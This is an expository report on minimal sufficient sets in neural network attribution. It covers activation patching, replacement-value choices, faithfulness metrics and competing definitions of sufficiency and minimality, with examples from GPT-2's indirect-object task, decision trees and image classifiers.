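# Minimal sufficient sets in neural network attribution and their stability across prompts

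## Attribution by intervention

Attribution in neural networks means tracing a model's output back to the parts of its input or internals that produced it. Many attribution methods work by intervention, in which the experimenter replaces the value of some part and measures how much the output changes. The experimenter can also keep a few parts and replace all the others. If the kept parts restore a fixed share of the original output, they form a sufficient set. Very small sufficient sets are attractive because a person can inspect them and because they look like explanations of the model's answer, though it is less clear whether they are.

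### Tokens, logits and a running example

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, called the prompt. The prompt is represented as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula converts these logits into the probabilities that each token comes next. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the probability of token *a* divided by the probability of token *b* equals e raised to the power logit(*a*) − logit(*b*).

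The running example is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which is 14 tokens for GPT-2, including the comma. The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this indirect-object task, generating sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things. They chose it because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, count it among the most studied tasks in the field. Wang's study used GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, orders of magnitude fewer than the systems now in general use. Most of the evidence on minimal sufficient sets comes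 from models of roughly that size.

The usual measure of success on the task is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* notebook for TransformerLens, a library for inspecting GPT-2 style models, reports logits of 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John" on a similar sentence about a bottle of milk. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable, at 70% against 4.5%. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the model favored the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, since words such as "the" and "them" are also possible continuations.

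That last figure is one reason to prefer the logit difference to the plain probability. Anything in the network that favours names in general raises both logits, and the subtraction cancels this effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that a part of the network can easily contribute a fixed amount to a logit, whereas its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty. The logit difference can also mislead, because an intervention that merely damages the model can lower the logit of a confident wrong answer and so look like an improvement. They advise checking the two logits separately.

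### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 and nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer carries a list of numbers called the residual stream (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), and each layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Two kinds of component do this. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. In the example, a head at the final "to" can fetch the name "Mary" from ten positions back. A layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes the numbers at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

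An experimenter may also want to select connections between components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every component that takes its output as a direct input. Selecting edges is more precise than selecting components, because a head may matter through one later head but not through another.

Learned features are finer still. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small separate network, rewrites the residual stream as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at any one time. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used one that turns the 768 numbers entering a late layer of GPT-2 small into 24,576 features. Another language model guessed a short label for each feature, such as "cryptographic keys", after inspecting what activates it. The software library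 *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) joins such features into a directed graph from the prompt to the answer.

Whether a set counts as small depends on the unit. Wang's explanation of the indirect-object task uses 26 attention heads, which is 18% of the heads in the model. If each head is counted separately at each token position, the same explanation uses 1.1% of the total.

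### Masking the input

The simplest intervention changes the prompt and leaves the inside of the network alone. The experimenter records the logit difference on the intact prompt, replaces every token outside a chosen set, runs the model again and compares the results. The content substituted for a removed token is called the replacement value, and no choice of it is neutral. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) lists the main options: zeros, an average over many inputs, the value from another input drawn at random, or the value from a deliberately altered version of the same input. Wang and his co-authors found that setting the model's components to zero gave noisy results. Later parts of a network may depend on an earlier part having its usual average value, which zeroing also removes.

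In the running example, the second "John" determines the answer. TransformerLens has measurements for a nearly identical sentence, in which John gave the bag to someone after a trip to the shops. The logit difference is 3.34 in favour of "Mary" with the sentence intact, and −3.20 when "Mary" replaces the second "John". This replacement changes which name is repeated. Replacing the same token with a third name, such as "Alice", would test whether repetition matters at all, since no name would then occur twice and the sentence would no longer point to either of the first two.

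### Activation patching

Masking can show that the second "John" matters, but not which heads use it. Activation patching applies the same idea to model components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model, which go as follows on the running example.

1. In the clean run the model processes the original prompt, and the experimenter stores the output of every component.
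2. In the corrupted run the model processes a corrupted prompt, a copy altered so that the behaviour under study disappears. Here the copy has "Mary gave a drink to" in its second half. The right answer is now "John", and the difference "Mary" minus "John" is negative.
3. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one component with its stored value from the clean run. The later layers compute from there as usual.

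If the patched run moves the logit difference back towards its clean value, the component carries information that separates the two prompts. For example, if patching a head gave 0.07 (an invented figure), the head would have closed half of the gap between the measured values of 3.34 and −3.20 above. The experimenter repeats the third run for every head, or every layer and position, to map the effects. In a TransformerLens experiment that patched the whole residual stream at one position at a time, the effect appeared at the second name in the early layers. It moved to the final token at layers 7 and 8, where the network carries the result to the position at which it must produce an answer.

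Such a map shows only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts have the same grammar, the same two names and the same need for a name at the end, so the components that handle those things do not appear. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that this pair cannot reveal how the model recognises that the sentence calls for an indirect object. The map also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found that swapping a name and adding random noise to the model's representation of it picked out different heads on the indirect-object task. On factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly appeared with swapped words. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use, though they call their evidence for this tentative.

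Patching can also be done in reverse, by inserting values from the corrupted run into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things, and that a component can pass either test and fail the other. Patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

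Patching takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and his colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Gradient methods avoid most of those runs. One backward pass gives the slope of the logit difference with respect to every component's output. Multiplying that slope by the gap between the component's clean and corrupted values estimates the effect of patching it, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Nanda reports that the estimate is good for small parts, such as the output of a head, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Kramár and his colleagues found that it can also miss important components. This happens when the slope is close to zero at the point where it is measured, even though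 a larger change would have a large effect, and when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

### Scores and sets

Patching components one at a time, or estimating the result with gradients, gives each component an attribution score. Selecting a set of components, however, implies that they are sufficient when acting together. The usual method, described by Mueller and colleagues, is to score every component and keep those above a threshold. But the individual scores may not contain the information needed to identify a sufficient set.

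Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy network to show why restoring components one at a time can mislead. In this network, component C depends on two others, A and B. Suppose C works only when both A and B do, and the corrupted prompt disables both. Restoring either one alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though restoring both recovers the full behavior. If C instead needs only one of them, each gets the full score, and a set containing both is not minimal.

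Real networks also compensate for removed components. Wang and colleagues identified three heads, the Name Mover Heads, that copy the remaining name to the output. Cutting these heads' direct contribution to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference. But when they removed the heads entirely and let the rest of the network respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead, which no list of scores from the intact network would have predicted.

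Restoring a single component is also a weaker test of sufficiency than keeping only that component and replacing the rest. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron (one unit of an MLP block) turns the combination into "Prize". Patching the neuron's clean output into a corrupted run restores "Prize" because that output already reflects what the head copied. But if the experimenter keeps only the neuron and replaces the head and both words, the neuron receives the wrong inputs and the model no longer produces "Prize".

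A claim about a set has to be tested on the whole set, by keeping its members, replacing everything outside it, and comparing the output with the full model's. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues formalize this test. The researcher specifies which parts are important and predicts that the output will not change when all other parts take their values from a different input. The average change in output measures how much this hypothesis leaves unexplained. Wang's 26 heads achieve 87% of the full model's logit difference when all other heads are held at average values. Those experiments left the MLP blocks intact, so the 26 heads are sufficient only with the MLP blocks in place.

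A set that passes such a test may not be the smallest that would pass. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers who report a circuit, a subgraph of components proposed to carry out a behaviour, typically do not claim that it is the smallest and test only that it is sufficient. The size of the set also depends on the threshold, the share of the output that the set must restore. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 1% of the components restoring 80% of a model's performance than by 10% restoring 90%. In such a case, a slightly stricter threshold makes the set ten times larger. A set found on one prompt may also not persist on the next. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran GPT-2 small on 300 indirect-object prompts and varied the item that changes hands. Researchers had treated these items as interchangeable, but the model failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which the item was "the keys" and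 on 7.5% of the others, by a strict measure that counts any first word except the right name as a failure.

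## When part of an input is sufficient

A threshold such as 80% needs a scale. The usual one has two fixed points, the output with everything kept and the output with everything replaced. For a set S of tokens or components:

share recovered = (output with only S kept − output with all replaced) / (output with all kept − output with all replaced)

In an invented example, suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4.0 with everything kept, −1.0 with everything replaced and 3.0 with only S kept. The full gap is 4.0 − (−1.0) = 5.0, and S recovers 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0 of it, a share of 0.8. S is therefore sufficient at a threshold of θ = 0.8 but not at 0.9. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models get parentheses wrong, requires an average score of 0.9 before counting a circuit as faithful to the full model.

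Mueller and colleagues favour this kind of scale because 0 means the set does no better than an empty one and 1 means it matches the full model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the measure that Wang and colleagues applied to their 26 heads, which divides the set's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting the fully replaced output. In the example that gives 3.0 / 4.0, or 75%, and an empty set would score −25% instead of 0. The 87% for Wang's heads is on this second scale, so it is not directly comparable with a share recovered of 0.87.

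The share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when some of the replaced parts were lowering the logit difference. If S alone gave a logit difference of 5.0, for example, the share would be 1.2. Such opposing contributions seem to be normal. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) adds up what each component contributes to the logit of the predicted token in 18 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The contributions against the token came to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. The share falls below 0 when S alone favours the wrong answer more strongly than a fully replaced input does. A logit difference of −2.0 would give a share of −0.2.

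Whether 1.2 is better than 0.8 depends on the purpose. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind single prompts, takes the absolute difference between the set's output and the full model's, divides it by the same gap, and subtracts the result from 1, with a floor of 0. Sets that give 5.0 and 3.0 therefore both score 0.8. This metric suits a researcher who wants to reproduce the model, but one who wants the parts that help with a task may be happy with 1.2. Mueller and colleagues accept both aims and give each its own metric.

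The formula fails when the gap it divides by is very small. If keeping everything gives 4.0 and replacing everything gives 3.5, a set that gives 3.0 scores −1. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports such a case in a transformer that writes mathematical formulas to fit data. Replacing every component's values with those from other inputs should have severely damaged its performance, but the model still produced the sine function where it belonged. Addition and multiplication also survived, apparently because they are so common in the training data that the model defaults to them. In such cases even the empty set is sufficient. Oskin found the same on 12% of predictions in a model built like GPT-2 small, and excluded those predictions.

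### Four definitions

The definition of the share recovered doesn't specify whether "the output with only S kept" comes from one run with one replacement or from many runs with different replacements. At least four definitions of sufficiency are in use, and a set can be sufficient under one but not another. Suppose an experimenter keeps S in the running example and fills the other positions in 100 different ways. The logit difference is 5.0 in 90 of the runs and −5.0 in the other 10. The intact prompt gives 4.0, as before.

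Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, use a definition that takes only one run to check. They choose a fixed replacement for each token and call S sufficient if the model's score on the resulting input is at or above a cut-off. Once the replacement is fixed, a threshold on the share recovered is equivalent to a cut-off on the score. In the first example, a share of 0.8 corresponds to a cut-off of −1.0 + 0.8 × 5.0 = 3.0. A set that is sufficient under one replacement may not be sufficient under another. With a cut-off of 3.0, S passes if the fixed replacement is one of the 90 and fails if it is one of the 10.

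*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) instead averages the output over replacements drawn from a reference distribution and requires this mean to lie within a distance ε of the original output. Here the mean is 0.9 × 5.0 + 0.1 × (−5.0) = 4.0, exactly the original value, so S passes even with ε = 0. The criterion constrains only the average, so S passes even though no single run gave 4.0 and the output favored the wrong name in one run in ten.

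A third approach counts decisions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines S as sufficient if the model's decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the rest of the input varies. The example set passes at δ = 0.9 and fails at 0.95. The formula draws the rest from inputs that contain S, so the replacement words can be ones that plausibly accompany the kept words. The weakness of this definition is that it ignores margins. If all 100 runs gave a logit difference of 0.5, "Mary" would beat "John" every time and S would pass at any δ, even though the share recovered would be only 0.3. For a language model, the experimenter must also define what counts as a decision, since "Mary" can beat "John" and still lose to "the".

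The strictest definition requires the decision to hold for every possible value of the rest of the input. Ten failures in a hundred rule S out, and so would one in a billion. This definition gives a guarantee and doesn't require choosing how to replace the other tokens. Bassan and colleagues note the common criticism that it makes explanations very large or uninformative. In the running example, if S has four of the 14 tokens, the decision must stay the same for every combination of vocabulary tokens in the other ten positions, including text that names someone else as the recipient, so probably nothing much smaller than the whole prompt would pass.

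The strict definition also guarantees that a sufficient set stays sufficient when a token is added, because the set was already sufficient for every value that token could take, including its actual one. None of the looser definitions guarantees this, because an added token may push the model towards the wrong answer. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* therefore calls a set super-sufficient if it stays sufficient however many tokens the experimenter adds. The problem also occurs in practice. When Oskin kept progressively larger graphs of components, each containing the smaller ones, the share of predictions preserved rose at first and then fell.

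### Sufficient or necessary

To test necessity, the experimenter reverses the sufficiency test, replacing S and keeping the rest. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* counts S as necessary if the output is then within ε of its value when everything is replaced, which means the remaining tokens have almost no effect on the output without S. Bassan and colleagues use a related but weaker concept, the contrastive reason, which is a set of tokens where at least one change to their values flips the decision.

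A sufficient set need not be necessary. For example, an invented classifier gives a text a score of 4.0 if it finds a mention of fast food and −1.0 if it does not. In "We had burgers and fries", keeping only "burgers" gives 4.0, a share of 1, so that word is sufficient. Replacing only "burgers" leaves "fries" in place and the score at 4.0, so "burgers" is not necessary. The same is true of "fries". This is an OR case, in which the score drops to −1.0 only if the experimenter replaces both words.

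In "We had a hot dog" the classifier needs both words, since "hot" alone could describe the weather and "dog" alone an animal. Keeping only one of them gives a score of −1.0, a share of 0, and replacing only one also gives −1.0. This is an AND case, in which each word is necessary and neither is sufficient. Carter and colleagues describe more general OR and AND cases, with groups of tokens instead of single words. The model's score is then the highest of the groups' scores in an OR case and the lowest in an AND case.

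Tests that replace one token at a time miss the OR case, because replacing either "burgers" or "fries" alone has no effect. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the usual name-copying heads are removed, are similar. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how well different rankings identify these heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounts for joint removals scored at least 0.94 with every replacement value tried.

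A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, so some researchers measure both properties. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a model's accuracy with only the circuit's edges intact, and again with only the edges outside the circuit intact. If the circuit is necessary, the second accuracy should be close to zero. If that accuracy is higher, the model has another route to the answer, though the circuit may still be sufficient.

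*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proposes searching for sets that have both properties, using a weighted sum of two gaps. The sufficiency gap is the distance from the original output when only S is kept, and the necessity gap is the distance from the fully replaced output when only S is replaced. With equal weights, "burgers" alone has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 5.0, for a total of 2.5. "Burgers" and "fries" together have a total of 0, but this set is twice as large, and readers can't tell from it that one word would have been sufficient.

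Papers do not all use "necessity" and "sufficiency" in the same sense. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates a probability of each, but defines the cause as a perturbation and the effect as a changed prediction. In this sense, replacing "hot" is sufficient to change the classifier's answer, which makes the word itself necessary for keeping that answer.

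### Choosing the replacement value

Under all but the strictest definition, whether a set is sufficient depends on the replacement value. An example from Chen and colleagues shows this, though they use it for a different purpose. A model receives three numbers and outputs 1 if the first minus the second is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. It ignores the third number. If the input is (1, 1, 1) and the replacement value is 0, no combination of replacements changes the output. The first number therefore looks as irrelevant as the third, and every set is sufficient, even the empty one. The share recovered is 0 divided by 0. But if the second number is replaced with −1, the difference becomes 2 and the output changes to 1.

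In a language model, the choice of replacement also changes the zero point of the scale. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4.0 on the intact prompt and 3.0 when only S is kept. A corrupted prompt that swaps the two names favours "John", so replacing everything might give −4.0. S then recovers 7.0 / 8.0 of the difference, or about 0.88. The corrupted prompts that Wang and colleagues used have three unrelated names, which should favour neither "Mary" nor "John". If replacing everything gives 0, S recovers 3.0 / 4.0, or 0.75. At a threshold of 0.8, S would be sufficient on the first test but not on the second, even though keeping only S gives 3.0 in both. In practice, that output would also change with the replacement.

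Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. They list six choices a researcher has to make, including the replacement value, and conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the test. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates each circuit together with a stated setting, which specifies what is replaced and where the new values come from.

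Zero is the easiest replacement value to use, but also the hardest to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Oskin shows that results can depend heavily on the replacement value. In a model with the same design as GPT-2 small, he tested sets of components that contribute strongly to a prediction, using three different replacement values.

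| Replacement value | Prediction survives when only the set is kept | Prediction changes when only the set is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 33% | 81% |
| Mean | 5% | 74% |
| Sampled from another input | 3% | 75% |

The necessity results hardly change, but sufficiency appears at least six times as common with zero ablation as with the alternatives. Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a position lowers the predicted token's logit. Zeroing everything outside the set removes those contributions too, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model for reasons unrelated to the components in the set.

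Carter and colleagues replace a missing input token with the mean of the vectors for all words in the vocabulary. They reason that an average input should not lead to a noteworthy decision, so it is a reasonable stand-in for missing information. Sampling random words instead takes a lot of computation, gives a different answer each time, and had about the same effect. They tested this by replacing 10,000 words in beer reviews, one at a time, and recording how a network's predicted rating changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was about −0.0007 with either method, with a standard deviation of 0.013 for the mean and 0.018 for sampled words. Using zeros, using a padding symbol, and deleting the word all changed the prediction more, which they took as a sign that the network treats those options as information.

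This is good evidence for replacing one word in a review, but a test of sufficiency replaces almost all of them. The average of many word vectors is also not itself a word, so the result may not carry over to a heavily masked prompt or to a modern language model. The method suits some data better, such as DNA. Carter and colleagues gave each of the four bases a weight of one quarter, which is already the standard way to encode a base that a sequencing machine could not read.

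A mean activation inside a network also depends on the inputs averaged. Miller and colleagues explain that, as with a corrupted prompt, whatever those inputs have in common survives the replacement. A set tested against an average over indirect-object sentences therefore only has to supply the right name, but if the average were over all kinds of text, the same set would also have to establish that a name is needed.

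*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses means as replacement values, while acknowledging that they can put the model in states it never normally reaches, affect its performance unpredictably and remove variation it relies on. The researchers had also tried patching from other inputs. This made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were less complete and the researchers found them unsatisfying, so a replacement that makes a set pass easily is not necessarily preferable.

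Sampled values are ones the component has really produced before, but they bring in content from another prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the current prompt, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. The experimenter wants to measure the effect of deletion. If a replaced head now outputs "Alice" as the missing name while the kept heads are still processing John and Mary, the model may fail because of the conflict rather than because the kept heads lack anything.

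A corrupted prompt reduces spoofing because it matches the original in all but a few tokens. Li and Janson consider it the best of the established options where it is available. But someone has to design the pair by hand, and some tasks may have no suitable pair. The replacement values also depend on the original prompt, so they can leak information that was supposed to be removed. A small set may then pass as sufficient because the parts outside it still contribute to the output.

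Their own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage on average. The experimenter finds this constant by gradient descent, minimising the average difference between the outputs of the altered and full models over many prompts. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because inserting random values does the average of the damage that each value would do as a constant, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Any excess damage from zeros, means or sampled values must therefore be spoofing.

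The excess was large. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, replacing a single component with the optimal constant did, at the median, 11% of the damage done by replacing it with zero, 33% of that done by using the mean, and 18% of that done by using sampled values. The best 1,000-edge circuits under optimal ablation deviated from the full model's output 62% less than the best under mean replacement, and 32% less than the best under corrupted-prompt replacement. These results suggest that small sets can account for more of the model's behaviour than older tests indicated.

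The result needs careful interpretation because the constants are fitted to make the remaining parts perform as well as possible, so they can contain information about the task, though not about a particular prompt. The method also needs varied prompts. With only one prompt, the best constant is the component's original value, so nothing is removed and every set is sufficient. Optimal ablation can therefore help find a circuit for a task, but it cannot identify which parts of the network were sufficient for one answer.

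Oskin found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the layer's input, whatever the model is about to predict. For single predictions, he replaced the removed components with the output of that function instead of zeros, which keeps the model closer to its normal states. A new search for sufficient sets then returned a median of 18 components, compared with 16 with zeros. A fixed set can thus fail when the replacement value changes, even though a set of similar size passes the new test. The similar sizes do not show that the two searches found the same components.

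## Smallest sets, irreducible sets and inputs with several of them

"Minimal" has two meanings in this field. A smallest set has the fewest members of all sufficient sets. An irreducible set is a sufficient set that falls below the threshold if it loses any one member. Every smallest set is irreducible, because if it stayed sufficient after losing a member, it would not be the smallest. But an irreducible set can be larger than the smallest one.

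| Tokens kept | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| a | 0.60 |
| b | 0.45 |
| c | 0.45 |
| a, b | 0.70 |
| a, c | 0.70 |
| b, c | 0.90 |
| a, b, c | 1.00 |

At θ = 0.5, token a is sufficient alone, so {a} is the smallest set. Any larger set that contains a is reducible, since the experimenter can drop the other tokens. The set {b, c} is irreducible too, because b and c recover only 0.45 each when separated. The two irreducible sets have no member in common. Someone who saw only {a} would conclude that the answer depends on a, while someone who saw only {b, c} would think a was irrelevant. The smallest set is also not the one that comes closest to the full output, since {b, c} recovers 0.90 and {a} only 0.60. (Other thresholds give other sets.)

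*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes the same pattern in a small decision tree, a classifier that tests an input's features in sequence. The tree has three features, and a set of them is sufficient if fixing it preserves the decision with a probability of at least 0.7. Fixing the third feature alone gives 0.70. Fixing the first two together gives 0.75, but fixing them separately gives only 0.60 and 0.56. So {3} and {1, 2} are both irreducible, and again they share no features.

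The literature uses these names inconsistently. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, call an irreducible set a "sufficient reason" and a smallest set a "minimal sufficient reason". *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), in which small language models learn to find such sets, uses "minimal sufficient reason" for any irreducible set. It also reports each answer's surplus, which is how many more members the answer has than a smallest set, and treats a positive surplus as padding. This is not always right, because {b, c} in the table above has a surplus of 1 although removing either member would make it insufficient.

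Many methods compute an irreducible set because a smallest one is much harder to find. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that this is true even for decision trees. Irreducible sets don't seem to be much longer. Audemard and his co-authors computed both kinds for decision trees and list the results for 12 datasets. The median size was the same in 11 of them, and in the other it was 14 features for the irreducible sets and 13 for the smallest. For trees, at least, the choice of definition affects which features are in an explanation more than it affects the explanation's length.

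### When adding a token destroys sufficiency

Adding tokens to a set can lower the share recovered, although in the three-token table every added token raises it. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) invented a rule-based model that scores beer reviews by adding up the scores for appearance, smell and taste, with limits at −1 and 1. "Amazing" is worth 1, "good" 0.6 and "bad" −0.6. A review that mentions an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste scores 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The words "amazing appearance" also score 1 by themselves, and a review with everything replaced scores 0, so these two words recover a share of 1. Adding "bad taste" lowers the share to 0.4, and then adding "good smell" restores it to 1. At θ = 0.5, the two-word and six-word sets are therefore sufficient, but the four-word set is not.

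Camburu and her co-authors point out that, for this review, the set "amazing appearance" omits the smell and the taste, although the model counted all three aspects in the same way. The smell and the taste happened to cancel out, which a reader may well want to know.

A word such as "not" can have a stronger effect. Suppose a classifier reads the review "Not bad, good" as positive, with these invented shares. "Good" alone recovers 0.8. Adding "not" makes "not good", which recovers −0.5. "Bad" and "good" together recover 0.2, "not bad" recovers 0.4, and the whole review recovers 1. At θ = 0.5 the whole review is irreducible, because dropping any one of its three words makes it insufficient. Yet "good" alone is sufficient, which an experimenter would discover only by dropping two words at once.

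If adding tokens never destroyed sufficiency, a set S that stops being sufficient when any single token is removed could not contain a smaller sufficient set. If it did, the experimenter could add the missing members of S to the smaller set until only one was left out, and the result would still be sufficient. That last token could then be removed from S without harm, which contradicts the assumption that every single deletion fails. The argument fails when an added token can destroy sufficiency, as "not" does.

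Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish a locally minimal set, which stops being sufficient if any single member is removed, from a subset-minimal one, which contains no smaller sufficient set. "Locally minimal" means the same as "irreducible" in this report. For a set of ten members, checking local minimality takes ten tests, while checking subset-minimality by brute force takes up to 1,023. They cite an earlier experiment on decision trees in which 99.8% of the sets found by testing only single removals were also subset-minimal. The share may be lower for language models, since negation is common in text.

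The same argument applies to the super-sufficient sets in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, which stay sufficient whatever is added to them. Adding a member to a super-sufficient set therefore always gives another super-sufficient set, so ten tests are again enough for a set of ten, provided that each one tests for super-sufficiency. In the review "Not bad, good", the word "good" is not super-sufficient because "not good" is insufficient, and only the whole review is super-sufficient.

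Verifying super-sufficiency takes many model evaluations, because a set of four tokens in a prompt of 14 is contained in 1,023 larger sets. Requiring super-sufficiency also does not make the answer unique, since {a} and {b, c} in the three-token table are both super-sufficient at θ = 0.5. If the original and fully replaced outputs are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the permitted deviation in both definitions, a super-sufficient set shares at least one member with every necessary set. Otherwise, replacing the necessary set would leave the whole super-sufficient set in place, and the output would have to be within ε of both the original and the fully replaced outputs, which is impossible.

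### How many sets one input can have

Decision trees allow exact counts, which can be very large. Audemard and his colleagues prove that, with n yes-or-no features, an input can have at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2) irreducible sets, even if the tree tests only log₂(n + 1) features before reaching a decision. With 63 features, such a tree tests six of them, and an input can have more than 431,000 irreducible sets. The number of smallest sets can also grow exponentially, so requiring the fewest members may still leave many sets.

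These are worst cases, but trees trained on real data also have many irreducible sets. One image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had 482,185,073,664 of them, some of which differed in many pixels. The following table gives medians per input for four of the datasets. The last two columns count the features that belong to every irreducible set and those that belong to at least one.

| Dataset | Irreducible sets | Smallest sets | Features in every set | Features in at least one |
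|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 16 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| recidivism | 10,387 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| spambase | 15,712 | 4 | 9 | 68 |
| mnist38 (3s and 8s) | 14,849,376 | 32 | 8 | 93.5 |

There are far fewer smallest sets than irreducible sets, but the typical input still has more than one. The irreducible sets for an input overlap. On spambase, a typical set had 15 features, about nine of which appeared in every set for the input. These counts use the strict definition of sufficiency, so they are of little use for estimating how many sets a language model would have at a given share recovered.

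The ambiguity comes from explaining one input at a time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that if the same features must be sufficient for every possible input, under the strict definition, there is exactly one irreducible set. It contains every feature that can change the decision on at least one input when it alone varies. A set that lacked such a feature would fail on that input, and the remaining features never affect the decision, so deleting features in any order leads to the same set. Bassan and colleagues note that this set often includes nearly all the features, which makes it a poor explanation of any particular decision.

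For neural networks, researchers usually have to search for sets and count what they find. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, looked for regions of an image that each preserve a network's label when average values replace everything else. They call these regions minimal sufficient views and require that no two overlap. In a photograph that the image classifier ResNet-101 labelled "Egyptian cat", they found six views, including one around the left ear and another in the stripes on the body. Other cat pictures had between three and six. Because the views do not overlap, each contains a different irreducible set, so there are at least as many irreducible sets as views. The number of views also depends on the search, which removes patches instead of single pixels and finds fewer views when the patches are larger.

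Having many views seems to be a sign of a well-supported prediction. Kawano et al. grouped the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by number of views. ResNet-101 was right on 53.8% of the images with one view, 80.8% of those with two and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Across 14 networks, they found a rank correlation of 0.93 between a network's average number of views and its accuracy. The correlation was 0.58 on CIFAR-100, another image collection. If the pattern extends to language models, the prompts that a model handles best will have the most irreducible sets, and these are often the prompts researchers choose to study.

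A stricter criterion yields fewer sets. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet picture into 49 patches and required a set of patches to retain at least 90% of the network's original confidence in its label. Their most thorough search found an average of 1.87 sets per image when no two could overlap, and 4.51 when two sets could share one patch. However, these averages do not fit the paper's breakdown by image, which shows only one non-overlapping set for 79% of the images and two for 15%, implying an average closer to 1.2. The breakdown still supports the main claim that some images have several separate sufficient sets, but it suggests that most have only one when overlap is forbidden.

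### Genuine sets and artefacts

A search that forbids overlap can also miss sets. Another of Camburu's invented models scores a beer only on its taste, and when several words of praise apply to the taste, it uses the strongest. In "Tastes good, refreshing", both adjectives are worth 0.6, so the model has two irreducible sets, {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}, and either gives the full score. Carter and colleagues search for sets with no words in common, so once "Tastes" is in one set, their search cannot find the other. Camburu and her co-authors regard both sets as genuine because each adjective supports the score in the full review.

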